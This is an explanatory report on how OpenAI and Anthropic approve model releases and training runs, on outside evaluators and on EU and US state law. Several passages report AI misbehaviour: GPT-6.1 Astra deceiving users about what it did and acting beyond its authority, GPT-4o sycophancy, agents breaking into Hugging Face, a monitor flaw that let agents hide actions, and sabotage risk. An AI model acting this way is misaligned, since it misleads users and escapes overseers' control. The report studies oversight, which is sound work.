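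OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. OpenAI now also prepares safety cases, including for training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a training run, it might consist of three claims: the model cannot reach the internet, monitors would detect any attempt to do so, and staff could stop the run in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a reviewer who doubts the claim about monitors can ask for them to be tested without rejecting the whole case.

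OpenAI's description is less clear about who approves the outcome. Decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI doesn't say which ones must be. A training run can last for weeks and change along the way, so it would help to know who can stop a run once the evidence behind its safety case no longer holds.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls well short of Altman's promise.

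Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The scope of a second METR assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, is not yet agreed.

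Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough and broad enough, and will also see safety case documents. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its work therefore looks more like specialist help for the first line than an independent check on it.

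The terms restrict what evaluators can see. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may examine only agreed models, periods and questions, and may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence published with them. Apollo can publish something it learned only from an employee if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may tell readers so.

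That last right improves on an earlier pilot. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

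The pilot is decent evidence that outsiders with good access can find serious problems that a company's own staff have missed. But an evaluator's finding affects a release only if someone at OpenAI acts on it. The published terms cover access and disclosure but do not give the four organisations a vote on releases. If Apollo concluded that a model had tried to deceive its developers, the chief executive would still decide what to do.

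As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this is closer to a compliance officer's job, and an external auditor could do it. Transluce's planned follow-up comes closest to such a check. It would take about eight weeks in early 2027 and include access to information on how test results inform release decisions. The follow-up could show whether the Safety Advisory Group's advice has any effect, if Transluce is allowed to see the advice and publish its findings.

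### How the published rules compare

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Internal subject specialists | Staff, whom the framework does not name |
| Who reviews | Colleagues, usually trusted outsiders, and sometimes formal outside reviewers | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts if it wants them |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Chief executive or a delegate |
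| Who can block or reverse | Apparently either executive; the board and the trust when their approval is compulsory | The board |
| What the company publishes | Redacted Risk Reports, with notice of each redaction | Test results and reasons for major deployments, with redactions where necessary |

Anthropic's rules make it harder for one executive to approve a dangerous release alone. OpenAI's rules make it easier to identify who made the decision and are clearer about the board's power to overturn it. In an ordinary case, a determined chief executive at either company would meet little formal resistance from subordinates, except from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

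These two arrangements do not necessarily represent the whole industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, through internal and external oversight, among the elements that developers' policies share, but METR also stresses that each policy takes its own approach. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI may therefore divide drafting, review and decision-making quite differently, and readers would learn little about who can stop a release from a shared promise of "oversight".

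Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and the decision rules in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework do not describe separate signatures by a safety lead and a compliance officer on an internal audit report. Both companies may use such signatures without disclosing it.

Anthropic commits in its policy to regular reviews of how it implements the policy, but it names nobody to conduct them or approve their findings. If the reviewers found that the Responsible Scaling Officer had misread the policy before a release, the published rules would not prevent the officer from editing or delaying the finding. A head of audit who reported to the board, as the Institute of Internal Auditors recommends, could issue the finding without the officer's consent.

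## How have approvals at AI companies worked in practice?

Six episodes between 2022 and 2026 give some idea of how approvals have worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. They concern releases, company policies and risk reports, and none involves approval of an internal audit report. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from former insiders, and both have reasons to give a one-sided account.

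### The Deployment Safety Board, 2022–23

While OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, it and Microsoft, its largest investor, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models and features before they reached users. Former insiders later complained that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, misreported what the safety board had approved, and that a test in India began before the safety board had approved anything.

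According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey based her account on what insiders told her. Toner herself made a broader accusation in a 2024 podcast, saying that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*.

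OpenAI replied that it was disappointed to see Toner return to these issues (Fortune, 2024). It cited an independent review of Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, which had concluded that concerns about product safety or security did not lead to the directors' decision. That conclusion does not settle whether the safety board had approved one enhancement or three, since the directors could have been misinformed about two of them and still have dismissed Altman for other reasons.

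A dated approval record listing each feature would show which ones had been approved. If Hagey's account is right, the directors had no such record in front of them when Altman spoke and relied on his summary of other people's decision.

The complaint about India is better supported. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress who wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI, cited press reports that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its search engine Bing in India in 2022, before the safety board approved the model. By their account, Microsoft first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. In 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, mentioned what seems to be the same test in her testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Courthouse News, she called it a sign that OpenAI was not upholding its safety processes.

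When two companies share a safety board, each still controls its own products, so either can start a test while the other thinks the review is still under way. A committee inside one company doesn't have this weakness. The effectiveness of an approval requirement depends on whether someone can keep the product switched off until it is approved, and it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI could have done that with Bing.

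Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, made a new allegation at the trial. She testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Murati answered "no" when asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth.

Murati now runs a rival AI company, but she is not obviously partisan. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the directors "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT in 2022 without communication with them. Her evidence deserves more caution because she works for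 one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. However, Toner had also complained that the directors learned of the launch from Twitter.

If Murati's testimony is accurate, a supposed legal clearance nearly replaced a technical review. The lawyers could at most have judged whether the rules required a safety review of that model, not whether the model was safe. Murati heard about the clearance by word of mouth from an executive who was not one of the lawyers. A company can guard against this with fairly little effort by accepting an exemption only in writing and only from the person entitled to grant it.

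The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the safety board.

OpenAI's arrangements had changed well before the trial. A plan of December 2023 set up the Safety Advisory Group and gave directors the power to reverse safety decisions, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). Under the plan, both executives and directors would receive safety reports. The directors' Safety and Security Committee followed in May 2024, and OpenAI (2025) described it as overseeing major model releases. Whether or not the dispute prompted these changes, they address the problem that Toner described, because directors who receive the reports themselves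 can check how many features were approved.

### Anthropic marks its own work, 2024

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy, it found four shortfalls, including the late tests and the tests without basic prompting techniques, which it disclosed in October 2024. In the third, a team replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's ability to work alone, but nobody updated the policy to match. In the fourth, some tests were not designed to establish a safety margin that the policy required. The margin was meant to give warning of danger before models grew roughly sixfold in scale, but Anthropic found that its methods could not support such confident predictions.

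Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. In at least two of them, breaking the rule arguably produced better evidence. The three-day delay gave staff time to elicit more of the model's capabilities, and Anthropic considered the replacement tasks a stronger test than the placeholders. A safety lead might well have recommended both changes, even though a compliance officer would have to record them as lapses.

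Anthropic addressed most of the shortfalls by changing its rules. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, resolved the ambiguity about placeholder tasks and rewrote the passage on the safety margin. It described a change in what staff do only for the missing prompting techniques, which was to start tracking such gaps systematically. It is sensible to rewrite a rule that nobody can follow, but a reviewer who checked the same conduct against the new policy a year later would have found fewer breaches. Anyone who approves a compliance review should therefore check whether the company resolved each shortfall by changing its conduct or by changing the rule.

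Anthropic did not name the people who carried out the review or approved its findings. But the internal report on the model's abilities had already disclosed the missing techniques, so someone approving that report could have seen the weakness and asked how much it mattered.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May, describes how the company had approved the update. Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests.

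OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to the model before launch, and some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The company relied on the test and trial results and launched the model despite the staff's concerns. It later called this the wrong decision but did not name who had made it.

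The favourable results were less independent of one another than they seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened an existing check on sycophancy. People who give flattery a thumbs-up will probably also like a flattering model in a trial, so the trial was unlikely to reveal the fault that the training had introduced. Of the reviewers, only the uneasy testers had much chance of noticing it.

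OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Its safety review would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if they couldn't be measured precisely and user trials looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. These promises addressed behaviour that the Preparedness Framework's tests don't cover, since a model can pass all of them and still encourage someone to stop taking their medication.

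The testers' doubts about this update look perceptive partly because it failed. OpenAI did not publish how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If testers object to one update in three and only one in thirty goes wrong, blocking a release whenever a tester objects would stop many harmless changes. A better rule might be that an objection triggers a short, targeted investigation, and that anyone who overrides the objection must write down why. A few days of testing how the model responded to bad ideas would probably have exposed this update's fault.

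### A footnote before a launch, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it applied to its more dangerous models. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under that standard.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. A footnote in the old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which means skilled people inside the company whom a government has recruited or coerced. The new version excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders as two separate groups. Anthropic therefore no longer had to protect the weights against an ordinary employee blackmailed by a foreign government, or against a very skilled engineer acting alone for money. The old wording arguably required protection against both, because the employee was not highly sophisticated and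 the engineer was not working for a government.

Anthropic described the revision to the footnote as minor and recorded it in a public changelog. The change may have been innocent, since insiders with legitimate access are extremely hard to defend against and the company may have concluded that the old footnote promised more than it had ever intended. The timing still matters because a company about to certify that it meets a standard has an obvious motive to make the standard easier to meet. Anthropic's public notice does not establish whether its security would have satisfied the old wording.

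The people signing can find everything in order without knowing that the criteria have changed. A compliance officer who compared the security measures with the policy in force on 22 May would have used the new footnote and might not have known about the old one. Approvers should see every change made to the criteria since the previous release, with the reasons and the name of whoever asked for it. If a change comes shortly before a launch, auditors could also report the result under both versions.

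### Two reviews of one sabotage report, 2025–26

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the work of the people using them, for example by quietly weakening safety research. It concluded that the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Two groups that had not written the report, METR and an internal team that looks for flaws in Anthropic's safety work, then published reviews of it.

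Both reviewers broadly accepted the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument for it. According to Anthropic, the drafting and the reviews led it to revise its account of how sabotage could happen, and supported changes to training meant to make a model's written reasoning a more reliable guide to what the model is doing.

This is a better result than most internal reviews can show in public. Readers could compare the report with the criticism of it, and the criticism had some effect on practice. But the reviewers were in an easy position. Claude Opus 4 had been on sale for five months, so no launch depended on their opinion, and neither group concluded that the risk was too high. The pilot therefore doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to a reviewer who rejected the report's conclusion.

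When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The policy then in force required a written case on sabotage once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Because Anthropic had promised to write the report anyway, less depended on that judgement.

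Later that month, version 3.0 of the policy introduced the broader Risk Reports. It is unclear whether anyone outside the company reviewed the August 2026 report. The policy requires outside review only under certain conditions, which that report may not have met.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of a review that stopped a launch. The company announced the decision in late September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

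Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal in an interview that thezvi quotes. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also exceeded its authority more often, going ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions.

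It is not clear from this account who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but OpenAI's published rules gave it to the chief executive or a delegate. Altman described it on television as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. His explanation and Jain's are compatible, since an assistant that misreports its own actions is both unsafe and a poor product. But they leave some doubt about whether the company would have stopped a model that customers loved and the safety team distrusted.

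That was roughly the situation with GPT-4o. Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a release, and in this case it did. The promise may have led to that decision, though OpenAI had other reasons to be careful by then. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it had stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

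Stopping was also a moderate setback for OpenAI. It already had a new flagship on sale, and the work on the next model was not wasted, but thezvi thought the decision left Anthropic with a clear lead among the most capable models. A harder test would be a model that OpenAI urgently needed and that failed by a small margin.

OpenAI made two further changes to approvals around this time, both concerning training rather than release. Under monitoring rules it described in August, an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary goes to safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the Indian test, by contrast, the product apparently went ahead while the safety board's approval was still pending. The pause rule will last only if false alarms are rare, because engineers who lose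 half a day's training to them every week will want it relaxed.

The other change came in guidelines for the safety cases that OpenAI wants before a training run starts. The guidelines list three senior approvers, who are the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. They also let staff record dissent by imagining beforehand how the run might fail. thezvi welcomed this but wanted the directors and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes as well, so that more than one level of management could stop a run. The list has no compliance officer, only technical people. That may be reasonable for a training run that stays inside the company, but a run can also affect other people's computers, as has already happened with OpenAI's agents, and that makes it a legal matter too.

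### What the public cases leave out

These episodes became public for different reasons. Insiders complained about the Deployment Safety Board, and hundreds of millions of people could see that GPT-4o had started flattering them. Anthropic routinely publishes its policy changes, and OpenAI chose to publicise its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which reflected well on the company.

An approval that works usually leaves much less public evidence. A safety lead might ask for one more test, which exposes a flaw and delays the launch by three days. Another might sign without reading the report, and the model happens to be harmless. In both cases, the public sees only an ordinary launch.

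Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, told reporters that the committee can ask the company to delay a release until certain safeguards are in place. Fortune (2025) reported that he would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has ever used this power.

Six known episodes at two companies are too few to estimate how often approvals fail. An estimate would be easier to make if companies reported each year how many releases their reviewers examined, how many they delayed or changed, and how often an executive overruled them. Publishing these figures would reveal few secrets about any model. Readers would still need to interpret them carefully, because a year without delays could mean that the reviewers were timid or that the engineers had fixed the problems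 before asking for approval.

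## What does the law require of those who approve?

The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models does not require a safety lead and a compliance officer to sign before a release, and neither do the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The EU code divides responsibility for risk among four groups of people. The three states mostly enforce the rules a developer has published for itself, so a company that promises two signatures risks a fine if it releases a model with one. Only Illinois requires a signature from a particular person, an outside auditor.

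### The four duties in the EU code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models because of the "systemic risks" those models pose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the European Commission appointed independent experts to set out a way of meeting these obligations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues; safety and security chapter, July 2025) divides the management of systemic risks into four duties and suggests who should hold each one.

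| Duty | Suggested holder | Nearest role in an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body | Board |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development, with managers below them | Risk acceptor |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or product development, such as a chief risk officer | Safety lead and compliance officer |
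| Assurance | A head of internal audit or someone similar, with outside help where appropriate | Auditor |

A company that assigns the duties in this way, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have met this part of the code. Other arrangements may also be acceptable. For example, a smaller company can give oversight mainly to a single director.

The most useful rule for approvals separates owning a risk from monitoring it. Under the suggested arrangement, a head of research cannot also be the executive who monitors the risks of the research department's models. It is less clear whether the rule excludes a safety lead who designed the misuse classifier. Building a safeguard is not obviously one of the "core business activities" that create risk, so that person could probably hold the monitoring post and assess a control they designed. The code mentions sufficient independence for risk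 staff, but only as one example of what indicates a healthy risk culture.

The code does not require a separate compliance officer. It calls for "at least one" executive to do the monitoring, so a company could appoint one person to judge both the technical evidence and the paperwork, or divide the work between two. The code does not forbid the person who monitors a risk from also voting on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who monitors the policy and helps decide whether to take a risk, could probably fit the suggested arrangement if the officer runs neither research nor product development.

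Under the code, auditors must assure the board that the company's measures are adequate, not just that they work as documented. A filter that performs exactly as documented could still be found inadequate.

Companies must also give the people with these duties enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a safety lead who has to borrow it from the research department to repeat a test may not get it until after the launch.

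### What counts as approval under the code

Under the code, a safety framework or model report is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. A company may require only the chief executive's approval, or it may require five signatures. Each company must describe in its framework how it will decide that an updated version is confirmed.

A company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation. The company must normally deliver its report on the model to the AI Office by launch. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Customers could therefore have the model for three weeks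 before the regulator sees the full case for its safety.

A slow approval can also delay disclosure. The company must send an updated report within five business days after confirming it, so if the compliance officer takes a month to sign, the AI Office may wait that month too. The code limits this delay by requiring companies to finish updates within a reasonable time. If the company has deliberately changed the model, it must complete the update before customers get the new version.

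At least once a year after launch, and sooner if there is reason to think the framework is failing, the company must assess adequacy (whether the measures suit the risks of its models now and over the next 12 months) and adherence (whether the company has done what the framework requires). These are close to the questions that a safety lead and a compliance officer answer. In the invented hacking test, the company would pass on adherence but probably fail on adequacy, because the testers gave the model no tools. The code does not require a different person to make each assessment.

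The code also restricts the person who accepts the risk. A company must set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance. If a model does not meet them, the company must add safeguards and assess the risk again. The chief executive in the invented case accepted a weaker classifier for six weeks. The code would allow this only if the remaining risk still met those criteria. If it did not, the next yearly assessment would have to include the departure from the framework and the reasons for it.

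Companies must keep track of key decisions so they can show them to the AI Office on request, but they may keep the records in different places and compile them only when asked. A one-page acceptance like the invented chief executive's goes further than the code requires.

### What signing the code commits a company to

The code is voluntary, so a provider can show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Samwald and colleagues warn that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that assigned all four duties correctly and then released a dangerous model could still breach the Act.

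The Act binds providers whether or not they sign the Code of Practice. The Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A Commission official who doubts an approval can therefore ask for the evidence behind it. The obligations fall on the provider, so the company has to answer the Commission even if its safety lead made the mistake.

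A recall harms a company much more than an awkward letter does, which gives executives a reason to take an internal objection seriously. But a recall comes after release, and it is less effective if users can download and keep the model's weights.

### California enforces a company's own rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which covers certain ways a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

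The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively itself. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out these processes. The law does not specify who should approve a release or how many people should approve it.

However, companies must comply with their own frameworks. Suppose a developer's framework requires both the safety lead and the compliance officer to approve each release. The compliance officer is on leave, and the head of product goes ahead with only the safety lead's signature. Even if the model turns out to be harmless, the company has broken its framework, and California's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A competitor whose framework requires only that "senior leaders review the evidence" could release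 a similar model without either signature and remain within the law.

This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. Publication partly counters this, because customers and journalists can compare companies' promises. A company can change its framework, but must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If this law had applied then, and the change had counted as material, Anthropic could have published its reasons as late as about three weeks after the release.

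### False statements and written objections

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, which makes the reviewers' paperwork important.

Before the invented audit, the company could probably have defended its published 95 per cent figure for the classifier if earlier tests supported it. Once the compliance officer had written that the figure was untrue, repeating it would be much harder to defend. The Attorney General would still have to show that the error was material, and a shortfall of just over one percentage point might not be. A failure to stop one multi-message attempt in seven is more serious if those attempts could lead to an attack on the scale the law covers.

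A company worried about liability would be unwise to have its reviewers write less down, because a record of careful checking is also its best evidence that it acted reasonably. If the safety lead examined the classifier and approved the published figure on good evidence, the signature would help the company even if the figure later proved wrong.

Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. One version required yearly outside audits from 2030, a start date that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said would give a young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. Later amendments added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another analysis by the committee. For the smallest company covered by the main duties, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A company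 that broke several rules could pay more, but the penalty alone is unlikely to persuade an executive to postpone a profitable launch.

### New York drops its responsible officer

New York came closer to requiring an accountable person. The first version of its RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required each large developer to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

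The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the whole text. Developers must now publish a framework much like California's instead of the safety protocol that had to designate those senior people, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

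The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer to name no employees except three points of contact, who receive enquiries from officials. A company could therefore name three people who have never read a safety test. The amended text also drops the prohibition on unreasonably risky releases, so approvers no longer have to decide whether a release meets that legal standard, which was largely a question for a safety lead. The remaining legal questions are mainly whether the company has followed its framework, made its reports and told the truth, and a compliance officer is better placed to judge most of these.

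The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The developer keeps the right to argue that another person, company or factor was responsible for any harm, such as a customer who misused the model or a firm that removed a safeguard. That argument is sometimes fair, but it means the problem of many hands can arise between companies as well as inside them.

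New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that may make rules and consider extra reporting requirements. The office could ask developers to identify the person who accepted the risk of each release, but the law doesn't require it to.

### Illinois wants an outside auditor's signature

The governor of Illinois signed the state's AI safety law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It has much in common with California's and New York's laws but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Neither of the other two states requires such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

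The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions do not stop it from hiring a different one the following year.

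The lead auditor must sign the final report to certify the results. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including how the developer designates and empowers the senior people responsible for them. That last requirement recovers part of what New York gave up, because it gives an auditor a reason to record that a company's safety lead can't delay a launch or reach the board.

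The Illinois audit examines compliance, but it can also bear on whether a model is dangerous, because the rules it covers include the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose the company in the hacking example announces that its model is a weak hacker, based on the test without tools. An auditor who checks only whether the test took place would miss the problem. To judge whether the announcement was misleading, the auditor would need to ask how customers will use the model, and perhaps repeat the test. Auditors are more likely to do this because the law requires audit firms to have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of these models.

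The audit is not a condition for releasing a model, so an auditor may discover in January that the developer released a model the previous March without an approval that its framework required. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It decides on the redactions itself, though it must describe and justify them where it can. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Yet the law exempts unredacted copies held by officials from freedom of information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

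A company's internal auditors cannot produce this report because the company pays their salaries, and approval by the head of internal audit does not replace the lead auditor's signature. Internal auditors can still help by finding a missing approval in time for the company to correct its procedures. Other legislators may follow Illinois. DLA Piper reports that independent audits are being considered elsewhere and points to a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act".

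### Who signs and who pays

| | Must a named person approve? | Must the reviewer be independent? | Who is penalised if the approval was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | No, unless the company's own procedures require it | Partly; under the suggested arrangement, the monitoring executive may not run research or product development | The company, under the AI Act |
| California | No, unless the company's framework requires it | No | The company, up to $1 million per violation |
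| New York (from 2027) | No, unless the company's framework requires it; the three named contacts only answer enquiries | No | The company, up to $1 million and then $3 million |
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | The lead outside auditor signs the yearly audit; nobody has to sign a release | Yes, for the yearly audit | The company, up to $1 million and then $3 million |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois penalties, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue. The audit provisions themselves set no penalty for a lead auditor who certifies a bad result, though the auditor might face a contract claim or lose clients.

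A company may have complied with all three state laws even if a safeguard fails after a safety lead honestly and reasonably judged it adequate. The laws penalize broken promises, misleading statements and missing reports. The penalties apply to the company, whereas some financial laws require named executives to certify reports personally. A safety lead who signs carelessly may lose a job or a reputation, but does not owe any part of California's or New York's penalties.

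### When a reviewer refuses to sign

California law gives reviewers some protection if they object. The protection covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. That should include most safety leads, but whether it includes a compliance officer depends on their duties. A developer may not punish covered employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

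If a reviewer shows that the report contributed to a demotion, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted the reviewer anyway. These provisions protect disclosing information and do not mention refusing to sign. A safety lead who silently withholds a signature may therefore have weaker protection than one who also sends their manager a memo explaining the danger. The state's general whistleblower law still applies and may help in either case.

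Large developers in California must also let these employees report concerns anonymously, and must share each report at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those it accuses of wrongdoing. Illinois also has whistleblower protections, but New York's law has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The quarterly deadline is too slow to stop a flawed approval in progress. If a chief executive overrules the safety lead two weeks before a launch, the directors may first read about it after customers have used the model for two months.

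## Does a second reviewer catch more errors?

A second reviewer usually catches some errors that the first missed, but fewer than the second reviewer's record when working alone would suggest. The gain is smaller if the two tend to miss the same errors, or if either checks less carefully than they would alone. The evidence comes mainly from hospitals, where two nurses often check a medicine before a patient receives it, and from recent experiments with AI models as reviewers. Neither setting closely resembles the approval of an AI safety audit, but the same problems could arise there.

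### The arithmetic of two approvals

Suppose a safety report contains a serious flaw, and two reviewers must both approve the report, so either can stop it. Each has the same probability, m, of missing the flaw. If their misses have correlation r, the probability that both miss it is:

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first part, m², is the probability that both reviewers miss the flaw by coincidence. The second part is the extra risk from what the reviewers share, such as their training or a misleading summary they both read. If r is 0, their misses are independent. If r is 1, they always miss the same flaws, so the formula reduces to m and the second reviewer catches no additional flaws.

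If two reviewers each miss 20 in every 100 flaws and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), only 4 flaws get past both. If r is 0.5, 12 do. In that case, the second reviewer catches only 8 of the 20 flaws the first one missed, despite catching 80 per cent of flaws overall.

The result is worse if each reviewer relaxes because the other is also checking. If both miss 40 per cent of flaws and r is still 0.5, the pair misses 28 in every 100, compared with 20 for one careful reviewer. At the same r, the benefit of a second reviewer is already gone when each person's miss rate reaches about 31 per cent.

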